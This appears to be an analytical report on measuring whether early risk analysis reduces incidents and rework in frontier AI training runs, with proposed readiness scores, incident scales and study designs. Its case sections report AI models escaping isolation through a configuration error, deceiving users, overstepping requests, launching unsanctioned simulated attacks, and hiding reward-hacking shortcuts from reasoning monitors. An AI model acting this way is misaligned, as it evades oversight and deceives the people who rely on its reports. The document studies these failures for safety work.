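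In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Guardian had reported a halt by 27 September. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore probably lasted about four weeks, twice as long as the summer pause.

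OpenAI had already identified the hazard and was installing the stronger network isolation it had announced in August. This was a suitable measure, but one faulty setting still let a model through. A longer threat model probably wouldn't have caught the error, but an automatic check of the network settings before each run might have, with very little effort.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the decision was made because the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. As a hypothetical example, a user might ask such a model to tidy a shared folder, and it might also delete colleagues' files and then deny doing so.

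OpenAI found this problem before release by testing for a hazard it already knew about. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the previous version, has sections on obeying restrictions and deceiving users, and also covers the model's behaviour in realistic work environments.

The decision meant that OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its developer conference. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, so it did not have to repeat pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, roughly a month after the planned launch of GPT-6.1.

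Running the same tests on partly trained versions might have revealed the problem sooner. If the behaviour developed gradually, OpenAI could have corrected the rewards and avoided wasting the rest of the training, but if it appeared only near the end, earlier tests would have found nothing.

The harm prevented is also uncertain, partly because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra. Withholding GPT-6.1 therefore prevented only the additional harm it would have done compared with GPT-6 Astra. Jackson describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, published the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, that found GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

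### A misplaced penalty at Google

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. For example, a model might write that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. In one training run, Google had a penalty for such shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the written reasoning.

The model then became less open about its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that shortcuts it discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model had greatly improved. The mistake was worse than an ordinary training setback because it damaged the evidence developers use to find other faults.

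The industry knew about both parts of this hazard. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) notes many publicised examples since late 2024 of models exploiting flaws in their tasks. OpenAI had also argued against putting training pressure on written reasoning, and *Scaling "Thinking"*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with a technical lead of Google's much earlier Gemini 2.5, discusses whether developers should avoid such pressure.

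Google doesn't intend to penalise what models write in their reasoning, so it needed to check that the training code followed that policy. Engineers could have checked this in minutes before the run by scoring two responses that differed only in their reasoning, one of which openly discussed a shortcut. A difference in the rewards would have shown that the penalty was affecting the reasoning.

Correcting the code later may leave the learned habit in place, so the developer may have to go back to weights saved before the error and repeat the training since then. If the error was present from the start of a 30-day run, this would waste two days of training if it was found on day two, and all 30 if it was found on the last day.

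### Avoidable rework and useful checks

Some of the costs in these cases came from finding a problem and dealing with it, and a developer would incur them however well it planned. The division below between these costs and the rest is a judgement, since none of the companies has published a full account of its costs.

| Case | Cost that earlier work might have avoided | Cost that would probably remain |
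|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Emergency changes and rollback | Writing a sycophancy test; correcting the rewards |
| Hugging Face incident | Investigation; emergency halt to research; harm to outside companies | Stronger isolation and monitoring; extra safeguards for Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Training after the problem first became detectable | Testing; withholding the model until it met the standard |
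| Google's penalty | Training after the penalty took effect | Checking the reward code |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a safety check that worked. Suppose the last stage of training a model costs $20m, and the model would already fail its safety tests halfway through. Testing it then would save $10m. The other $10m would still have been spent on a version the company couldn't sell, but users would be protected whether the test came halfway through or at the end. Counting the entire $20m as a planning failure would double the avoidable cost and leave out the harm prevented.

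The number of models a company withholds would be an equally misleading measure of safety. A company might withhold many models because its training is poor or because its tests are good, and a company that never withholds one might be releasing models it should have withheld.

### What a delay costs

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was expensive, but its cost alone may not justify early analysis. In the invented break-even example, the analysis pays off only if the later loss (L) exceeds about $29m, and Fortune's highest estimate for the investigation is about half that. With L at $15m and the other values unchanged, the analysis would have a net loss of $1.14m.

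The pause could easily make up the difference. If it left 50,000 chips idle, each costing $2 an hour, two weeks would cost 50,000 × 336 × $2 = $33.6m. However, a company can often use the chips for something else, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on its products. The company's loss is then the income or knowledge the delayed run would have produced, minus the value of whatever it used the chips for instead.

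In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). When capacity is this short, extra monitoring not only uses electricity but also takes computing power away from customers or research.

A delay can also help competitors. Jackson reports that some users responded to the shelving of GPT-6.1 by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Those who do switch may not come back when the next version is ready. Jackson also expects Google, SpaceXAI and Meta to have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns while they try to catch up.

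Anthropic said that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that is true, it supports doing safety work early. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers, and Axios says that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents.

OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and it has proposed shared rules for when to stop and check safeguards (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. Siddiqui notes that an agreement might be hard to reach. A shared pause would reduce each company's competitive disadvantage, but not what it loses by leaving a run unfinished.

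Competition makes an emergency pause more damaging to a developer, which raises the value of finding hazards before training. But it also makes executives less willing to wait for the analysis, as OpenAI's response to its employees' security warnings suggests, and this lowers d.

Most of the delays with known dates were fairly short. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card less than four weeks after deciding that the model might be at the Critical level. The summer pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and the one after September's incident lasted about four. Short delays can still matter in a market where users switch quickly, but they are small compared with the years that late changes can add to a refinery project.

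### Preparations that were ready in time

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security measures to work with the model. Forlini reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at this point, and that the company had never before paused development over safety.

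The rule probably made the decision easier, because OpenAI didn't have to negotiate a new policy while an expensive run was waiting. But the safeguards weren't ready, so Astra's training and tests had to wait while engineers built them. The layers of protection that Coulton described in December 2025 were for models at the High level, and eight months later OpenAI had a model that might be a level higher.

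Google also had safeguards ready. It sets early-warning thresholds below the levels at which it considers a model dangerous, which leaves time to prepare. In 2025, its review found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the early-warning threshold for helping people with few resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Google had put precautions in place while it was still evaluating the risk.

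The model also met the early-warning threshold for cybersecurity. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already met it, so Google could expect the hazard before it had results for the new model. Some of the protection started with the training data. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists safety filtering among the steps used to prepare that data.

Advocates of early analysis hope for this pattern, in which a company defines a warning level, a model approaches it, and the company has safeguards in place before anyone is sure they are needed. This doesn't establish that the safeguards prevented an attack, because a successful safeguard is hard to distinguish from an unnecessary one. Perhaps nobody would have used the model to make a weapon, or perhaps a determined person could still get around the safeguards.

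Anthropic made a similar choice at a later stage. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, in June 2026, and that a senior manager called the release "deliberately more conservative". Restricting a model at release cannot prevent harm during earlier testing.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

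The four main cases attracted attention because something went wrong or a launch was cancelled. Cases selected this way can't be used to estimate an incident rate, and they can even make useful planning look useless.

Suppose developers carry out 100 training runs, 80 with an early risk analysis and 20 without. Eight of the 80 runs with an analysis lead to incidents, a rate of 10%, compared with four of the 20 without, a rate of 20%. The runs with an analysis have half the incident rate, but a researcher can calculate this only by including the 88 runs in which nothing happened. Someone who studied only the 12 incidents would find that two-thirds followed an early analysis and might conclude that it doesn't work.

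Disclosure also affects which incidents outsiders can study. Three of the four cases come from OpenAI, possibly because it has more failures, reports more of them, or gets more scrutiny from journalists. Companies don't always report promptly. Jackson says that OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

Hindsight can also make an incident look easier to predict than it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had supposedly ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told an ending did. Similarly, anyone who knows that GPT-4o became too flattering will find it easy to see the danger in a reward based on users' approval.

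OpenAI's review shows that a warning can seem clearer after an incident than before it. OpenAI wrote that, looking back, the testers' comments "were hinting at something important". Before the launch, the comments were vague doubts, the test results were good, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

Whether such doubts should stop a launch depends on how often testers also have them about sound updates. Suppose five updates in 100 have a serious fault, and testers have doubts about four of those five. If they also have doubts about 30% of the 95 sound updates, holding back every doubtful update would delay about 28 sound ones to catch four faulty ones, or about seven for each. That might still be worthwhile for a product with 500 million users, but testers' doubts are a much weaker warning than they seem after a failure.

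Evidence from before a failure is less vulnerable to hindsight. OpenAI's rules against sycophancy, its employees' warnings about security and its argument against penalising written reasoning all came before the related failures. But each concerns a broad type of danger, and a developer still has to choose in advance the few that deserve a test or an expensive safeguard, as the designer of the skylight in Behm's study had to.

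A fairer assessment would track every hazard listed in the risk documents written before each run. Before learning what the models later did, reviewers would judge which warnings deserved action.

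## What would an AI developer have to record to test the link?

For every training run, including those where nothing went wrong, a developer would have to record how well it had prepared, any problems that followed, how much the model had been used by then, and what the repairs cost. No leading developer publishes these records. The scheme proposed below combines existing tools from construction, software engineering and AI testing, but nobody has yet tried the combination.

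### A readiness score

The PDRI, the checklist that construction teams use to rate their plans, is a convenient model. An AI version could have ten elements. The team rates the gap in each from 0 (complete) to 4 (not started), so a lower total is better and the worst is 40. An independent reviewer then rates the quality of the same work on the same scale, with a 4 for anything missing. The ratings here are invented:

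| Element | What complete work includes | Team: completeness | Reviewer: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Steps to each serious harm, during training as well as after release | 0 | 2 |
| Forecast | Predicted test scores, with a margin of error | 1 | 2 |
| Thresholds | Scores that trigger stronger safeguards or a stop | 0 | 1 |
| Tests | Trials on smaller or earlier models | 1 | 1 |
| Training data | A check of the filters on a sample | 0 | 1 |
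| Rewards | A search for loopholes in the scoring code | 2 | 3 |
| Safeguards | Working versions that testers have attacked | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation and monitoring | A check of the network settings; alerts for every task with tools | 1 | 3 |
| Owners | A named person for each risk, with the power to stop the run | 0 | 0 |
| Dissent | A written critique and the team's answers | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **17** |

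The team has finished most of its paperwork, but the reviewer finds about twice as many gaps. For example, the threat models might cover in detail how criminals could misuse the released model, but leave out what the model could reach if its isolation failed during a test. A score based only on completeness would rate that plan highly and reward teams for filling in forms.

Two reviewers may disagree about what deserves a 2, so the Construction Industry Institute's *PDRI for Industrial Projects* (2019) describes every rating for each element in detail, with examples. An AI developer could do the same. For the rewards element, a 0 could mean that outsiders spent two days attacking the scoring code and the team fixed every loophole they found. A 2 could mean that the team reviewed its own code, and a 4 could mean that nobody reviewed it.

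The reviewer can also measure the review's quality directly by planting faults. If a colleague hides ten loopholes in a copy of the scoring code and the team finds four, the review is weak, even if its report is long. A developer can check its tests similarly by running them on a small model it has deliberately trained to misbehave.

The Construction Industry Institute's *Project Definition Rating Index (PDRI) Overview* recommends that larger or more complex projects use the index more than once before the funding decision. An AI developer could score a training run once while it can still change the training data, and again the day before the run starts. The team would use the first score to decide what to fix and compare the second with later incidents. The developer should deposit a copy of the second score with an outside organisation before the run, so that nobody can adjust it once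 the results are known.

### Where the weights should come from

As a starting point, the example gives all ten elements equal weight. The PDRI's weights come from expert judgement. The Construction Industry Institute's *Development of the Project Definition Rating Index for Small Industrial Projects* reports that 65 professionals at five workshops judged the priority of that version's 41 elements. Those professionals could draw on many finished projects. Few people have seen more than a handful of the largest AI training runs, so expert opinion about which preparations matter most for them is much less reliable.

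The weights can instead come from outcomes, as they did for safety practices in the Construction Industry Institute's *Measuring Safety Performance with Active Safety Leading Indicators*. The researchers listed 104 practices that a construction project can set up before work begins, and asked staff on 57 US projects which ones they used. Among the 28 projects with at least 50,000 hours of work, they then compared the injury rates of projects that used each practice with those of projects that didn't.

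Ten practices stood out, including the owner's review of the contractor's safety plan and a minimum ratio of safety staff to workers. Projects that used three or four of them averaged 2.86 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours, and projects that used nine or ten averaged 0.43.

Nearly every project had a written safety plan, so having one was not among the ten. A plan may well prevent injuries, but it can't explain why some projects have more injuries than others. Recording whether a company has a published safety framework would probably be just as uninformative for the leading AI companies.

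The gap between 2.86 and 0.43 is also probably too large, because the researchers used the same 28 projects to choose the ten practices and to test the combined score. If all 104 practices were useless, about five would still pass a 5% significance test by chance, and one of the ten didn't quite pass it (p = 0.053). Another required everyone to wear steel-toed boots, which may simply be common on strict sites.

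AI developers should therefore set the weights using one group of runs and test them on later ones. For example, if runs with poor isolation have three times as many serious incidents as the rest, while runs with poor forecasts have no more than average, isolation should get far more weight than forecasts. Until there are enough runs to do this, equal weights are safer than weights fitted to a few incidents.

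### Counting incidents fairly

A developer can't simply add up incidents, because a blocked attempt to open a website is not equivalent to a break-in. A simple scale could have five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near miss that a safeguard stopped | A monitor blocks a model's attempt to reach an outside server |
| 1 | Breach of a safety limit without harm | A model gets out of its test environment but changes nothing |
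| 2 | Limited and reversible harm | An agent deletes a colleague's files, and a backup restores them |
| 3 | Serious harm to outsiders or to many users | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| 4 | Death, serious injury or losses above $100m | A cyberattack on a hospital that leads to a patient's death |

Researchers should report each level separately. Level 4 events are too rare to compare between developers, but level 1 and 2 events may be common enough to show a difference. A developer that installs better monitoring will record more near misses, so these need particular care. Whoever assigns the levels should not know the readiness score, because it could influence borderline decisions.

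The number of incidents also depends on exposure, which is how much opportunity there was for one to happen. Construction companies divide injuries by hours worked, usually in units of 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full-time for a year. At an average rate of one injury per 200,000 hours, a project at the safety study's 50,000-hour minimum has a 78% chance of having no injuries, so an injury-free record is weak evidence that the project was safe.

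For AI, the best measure of exposure depends on the hazard. Mistakes in setting up training are best counted per training run. Harmful answers can be counted per user or per token the model writes. For agents, which act on computers with little supervision, the natural unit is the agent-hour, or one agent working for one hour.

Suppose one developer has six level 2 incidents in 3 million agent-hours and another has four in 500,000. The first has more incidents, but its rate is two per million agent-hours and the second's is eight. Agent-hours will become harder to compare over time, because a faster model does more in an hour and has more chances to cause harm. Recording the number of actions as well would help.

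A developer should also calculate its incident rate using only the hours it monitored. If it found four incidents while monitoring 40% of 5 million agent-hours, the rate is four in 2 million, or two per million. Dividing by all 5 million would give 0.8 per million, which assumes that no incidents occurred in the unmonitored hours. Applying the higher rate to all 5 million hours still assumes that the unmonitored work was equally risky.

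### Adding up rework

Rework takes computing power, staff time and days of delay, which a developer can add together only after converting them to money. Suppose a flawed reward forces a developer to repeat part of a run:

| Item | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | 500,000 chip-hours | $2 per hour | $1.00m |
| Staff time | 3,000 hours | $150 per hour | $0.45m |
| Delay | 10 days | $200,000 per day | $2.00m |
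| **Total** | | | **$3.45m** |

If the run's planned budget was $50m, the rework cost 6.9% of it, a share that researchers can compare with other runs. The three amounts should also be published, since the total depends heavily on the price of a day's delay. The company should fix that price before the run, because after an embarrassing incident it might prefer a low one, while a safety team asking for a bigger budget might prefer a high one. The price must exclude the cost of the repeated training, or the total will count that cost twice.

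Each entry should record when the fault arose, when someone found it and what the repair took, as the logs from the 171 software projects did. AI developers already have much of this data in their computing bills, code histories and staff calendars, but these records usually leave out the reason for the work. For example, a bill for 500,000 chip-hours doesn't show whether the developer used them for a planned experiment or a repair.

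### The escape rate

Incidents and rework can take a long time to appear, so it helps to have a quicker measure of whether the analysis found the right hazards. An escaped hazard is one that people first discover after the stage at which the analysis was meant to find it. If that stage ends when the run begins:

escape rate = hazards first found after the run begins ÷ all hazards found

Suppose analysts list 28 real hazards before a run, and people find another 12 later. The escape rate is 12 ÷ 40 = 30%. If they found seven of the 12 during training, four in later tests and one after release, then only 1 in 40, or 2.5%, was still undiscovered at release. A developer should report both figures.

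The same list gives a rough value for d, the chance in the break-even formula that analysts find a hazard and someone acts on it. If the developer acted on 21 of the 28 early warnings, d is about 21 ÷ 40, or 0.53. The true value is probably lower, since the list will be missing hazards that nobody noticed.

Before training starts, a developer could estimate how many hazards its risk analysis has missed by having two teams analyse the planned run without talking to each other. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake from two separate catches. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 16, and eight are on both lists, the second team found 40% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 40% of all hazards, there are 16 ÷ 0.4 = 40 in total. The teams have found 28 between them, so about 12 remain. The estimate will be too low if some hazards are hard for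 both teams to see, which seems likely for a new kind of model.

The escape rate is easy to distort. If testers search harder after the run and find eight more hazards, the rate rises from 30% to 20 ÷ 48, or 42%, even though the early analysis was no worse. If the analysts instead split each of their 28 hazards into two, the rate falls to 12 ÷ 68, or 18%. To keep the figures comparable, developers would need to do the same amount of testing after each run and use the same cut-off date, perhaps a year after release. They would also need an outside reviewer to merge duplicates and count false alarms, because a team could get a very low escape rate with a useless list of every imaginable danger.

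### What existing records can supply

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, is one of the best-known sources. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The rise could reflect more dangerous models, more users or more interest from journalists. The database mainly covers products in use, so it offers little evidence about faults that a company discovers in training, and it doesn't record how much people used each product.

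Legally required reports reveal more about what happens inside the companies but cover a narrow range of events. Under California's SB 53, developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An update that makes a chatbot flatter its users would not count, nor would a wasted month of training. The office is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, but readers won't be able to use them to match an incident to the preparations for a particular training run.

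The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. These reports go to the authorities, not the public.

System cards describe tests and safeguards in more detail. Ziosi and colleagues note that adoption of such documents is uneven. Developers also usually publish them after training, when it is too late to check what they expected beforehand, and may never publish one for a model they withhold. Leaving out withheld models would remove some of the most expensive rework from the data.

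Only internal logs could provide all the measures, and even they have gaps. If OpenAI's logs show more incidents after July 2026 than before, this may be because the company widened its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident.

Reporting bias, the tendency for some incidents to be recorded more often than others, could even reverse the result. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents. The careful one notices 18 and publishes 15, while the careless one notices five and publishes three. The careful developer then has five times as many incidents in public records. If it also prepares its runs better, a researcher using those records would conclude that preparation causes incidents.

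### Who could do the scoring

Outsiders with access to the logs are best placed to avoid this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators see a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Bank inspectors and nuclear regulators already work similarly. In the first such assessment of an AI developer, in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

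Both Anthropic and OpenAI let in more assessors that autumn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Some of the four will see the records needed to test the link, though none is there to score preparations before a run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to give METR partly trained versions of the model and monitoring records from its largest reinforcement learning run. That would be enough to start counting incidents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists safety case documents and transcripts from earlier training runs among the material its staff will review. The staff could use the documents to rate the quality of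 a plan.

Time is one obstacle, because a fair test has to follow a run from its plan until perhaps a year after release. Transluce will be at OpenAI for six weeks, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will be there for four months. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would suit this test much better.

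Assessors may also lack access to the evidence they need. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Staff often first mention a hazard that the risk analysis missed, or explain that a week of training went to fixing an earlier problem, in conversations with each other. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

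Restrictions on publishing could bias the results. Transluce is not allowed to publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule applied to a study of readiness, the public data would omit every run whose model the company withheld. METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*) lacks most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended on the missing evidence.

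A readiness score shouldn't raise that concern, because a rival learns almost nothing from knowing that a plan scored 17 out of 40. Before the run, the developer and the assessors could agree not to redact scores, incident rates or escape rates. Agent-hours and tokens are more sensitive because they reveal the size of the run, so the assessors might publish only the rates and let another evaluator check the calculation.

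The assessors would also have to be independent of the plan and the result. Someone who helped write a threat model has a reason to rate it well, so advisers shouldn't do the scoring. Different people should rate readiness and incidents. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company. Both measures help, though an unpaid assessor may still want to be invited back.

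Companies' results would be comparable only if they all used the same scale. At a conference in October, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that inconsistent methods make AI evaluations hard to compare. A joint exercise has some precedent in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Another route is Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. If a company committed in its framework to recording a readiness score before every run, the auditor could at least confirm that the score existed and that nobody had changed it afterwards.

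## What study could separate the effect of planning from other causes?

A randomised study could separate the effect of planning from other causes, because the size of the risk and the quality of the developer would not influence which cases get deeper analysis. Developers carry out too few large training runs to randomise whole runs, so it is more practical to randomise something smaller, such as the hazards within a run.

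### Noise in rare events

Even a complete record of incidents can mislead when incidents are rare. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined how many hours a construction company must work before its injury rate is statistically meaningful.

A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a recorded rate of 1, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its recorded rate doubles, but the difference is not statistically significant. To estimate a rate of 1 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours, or 150,000 people working full-time for a year.

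Large companies have the same problem. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and another with 24 injuries in six million hours has a rate of 0.8. Chance could easily produce that gap, even though the first rate is nearly twice the second.

Hallowell and colleagues also analysed the records of ten companies. Past injury rates were reasonably predictive only with at least 100 months of data, and changes in the injury rate were not associated with deaths. The paper reports a total of 3.26 trillion hours worked over 15 years, which would take more than 100 million full-time workers. That figure is probably a mistake, but the confidence intervals don't depend on it.

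The researchers conclude that companies should not use injury rates to judge whether a safety measure works, and they acknowledge that they did so in their earlier research. The link IPA found between project definition and injuries is less exposed to this problem because it pools about 3,000 projects, but pooling does not remove confounding.

An AI developer that has one serious incident this year and none the next has learned almost nothing about whether its new planning process works. It also can't assume that fewer minor incidents make a catastrophe less likely, since the two may have different causes, as injuries and deaths in construction seem to.

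### How many training runs would a study need?

Imagine a study that compares n well-prepared runs with n ordinary ones. Ordinary runs have an average of λ incidents each, and good preparation halves that. If incidents happen independently of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The required number of runs then follows in four steps:

1. The ordinary group should have nλ incidents in total and the well-prepared group nλ/2. The natural logarithm of the ratio between them is ln 2, or about 0.693.
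2. The variance of the logarithm of a Poisson count is roughly one divided by the expected count. For the difference between the groups, the variance is 1/(nλ) + 2/(nλ) = 3/(nλ).
3. To have an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This gives ln 2 = 2.80 × √(3/(nλ)).
4. Solving for n gives n = 2.80² × 3 ÷ (ln 2)² ÷ λ, or about 49/λ.

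The study needs 25 runs in each group if there are two incidents per run, and 490 if there is one incident in every ten runs. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (Cundill and Alexander, 2015) tested this kind of formula on 10,000 simulated data sets for each of many settings. The formula worked well for Poisson counts, though it slightly overestimated the sample size needed when the effect was large.

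Real incidents tend to cluster. One faulty network setting might cause five incidents in a single run while the next four runs have none, which makes the average of a small group less reliable. Medical researchers face this with asthma, because some patients have many more attacks than others. The formula in Chen, Röver and colleagues (2026), in *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates*, allows for clustering with a parameter, φ, that raises the variance from λ to λ(1 + φλ). For a halved rate, it becomes:

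n ≈ 49/λ + 33φ

If λ is 2, a φ of 0.5 raises the number of runs needed per group from 25 to 41. Chen and colleagues estimated a φ of about 1.5 from 62 asthma trials, which would require 74 runs per group. Nobody has published an estimate of φ for AI training. Watching each run for longer would increase λ but wouldn't reduce the part of the formula that depends on φ, so with a φ of 1.5, a study needs at least 49 runs per group however many incidents each run has.

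Halving the rate is also optimistic. With the values in the break-even example, early analysis prevents only 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the loss. Detecting a 28% fall in incidents takes about 174/λ runs per group, or 87 when λ is 2, even without clustering.

There aren't enough large runs for this. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models across all developers that were trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a historical median of three notable models a year that used more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest run. At that rate, 50 runs would take about 17 years. Epoch AI's central projection is 11 such models a year by 2030, and even at that rate 50 runs would take several years.

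Neither count includes separate reinforcement learning runs on the same base model. Including them would add cases, but runs that share a base model share its faults, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent runs.

### Four ways to get the wrong answer

Collecting more runs reduces noise but not bias. If managers decide how much analysis each run gets, they will probably choose more for the runs that worry them. Doctors similarly give the sickest patients the most treatment, which can make a useful treatment look harmful. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* calls this confounding by indication.

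If managers order deep risk analysis mostly for hazardous runs, comparing analysed runs with the others makes planning look less useful than it is. For example, suppose that without deep analysis, 50 hazardous runs would have six incidents each and 50 easy runs would have two each. Deep analysis halves both numbers, and managers order it for 40 of the hazardous runs and ten of the easy ones. The analysed runs then average 2.6 incidents and the others 2.8, so the comparison shows a 7% reduction when the true reduction is 50%.

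Differences between developers usually distort the result in the opposite direction, making planning look more effective than it is, because well-run companies also prevent incidents in other ways. In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) found that, among 31 utility and construction organisations, those with fewer past injuries later gave better safety briefings before each job. The later briefings can't have prevented earlier injuries, so something else about these companies, such as their management, probably explains part of the link between briefings and injuries.

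Careful developers may also seem less safe because they notice more of their incidents. Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023) call this effect surveillance bias in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*. In *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, Mohan, Guru and colleagues (2026) reviewed patients who had received drugs to prevent blood clots. The share with a recorded clot ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively doctors looked. If planning cut an AI developer's incidents from ten to five while better monitoring raised the share detected from 40% to 80%, the developer would record four incidents both before and after.

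Teams may also inflate their readiness scores. This usually makes a real benefit look smaller, because some badly prepared runs are counted as well prepared. If 50 well-prepared runs have one incident each, 50 badly prepared runs have two each, and half of the badly prepared runs get good scores, the well-scored runs average 1.33 incidents and the rest average two. Good preparation then appears to cut incidents by a third, when it actually halves them. The bias reverses if teams also hide incidents, since their runs will seem both well prepared and safe. Bayona and colleagues warn that companies are especially likely to underreport injuries when rewards depend on the count, so developers should not tie bonuses to either the readiness score or the number of incidents.

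### Five workable designs

Random assignment deals with the differences in risk and in quality, and regulators have already used it for one safety measure, workplace inspections. Studies of inspections without random assignment gave conflicting results, partly because inspectors often choose places with recent accidents, according to *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014). California, however, chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%).

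An AI study could use any of these designs:

| Design | Comparison | Outcome | Result that would count against front-loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards within a run | Hazard types that a random draw assigns to deep or standard analysis | Incidents and repair costs for each type | Deeply analysed types cause as much trouble as the others |
| Teams in random order | Teams using the new process and teams still waiting for it, in the same quarter | Incidents and rework per run | Both groups of teams do equally well |
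| Small models | Projects that must plan first and projects that may start at once, with equal budgets | Faults in the finished models | Planning first leaves as many faults |
| Pooled records | Better- and worse-prepared runs at the same developer | Incident rate and rework as a share of budget | Similar runs do equally well whatever their readiness score |
| Forecasts | Predictions made with and without deep analysis | Accuracy of the predictions | Deep analysis doesn't improve accuracy |

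A study that finds no difference is evidence against front-loading only if it was large enough to detect a worthwhile one. In the break-even example, the analysis and the early measure cost an average of $2.4m, and the expected loss without them is $18m, so planning saves money only if it prevents more than 13% of the loss. A confidence interval from a 5% increase in losses to a 10% reduction would therefore be evidence against front-loading, but one from a 20% increase to a 50% reduction would be inconclusive because it includes effects on both sides of that threshold.

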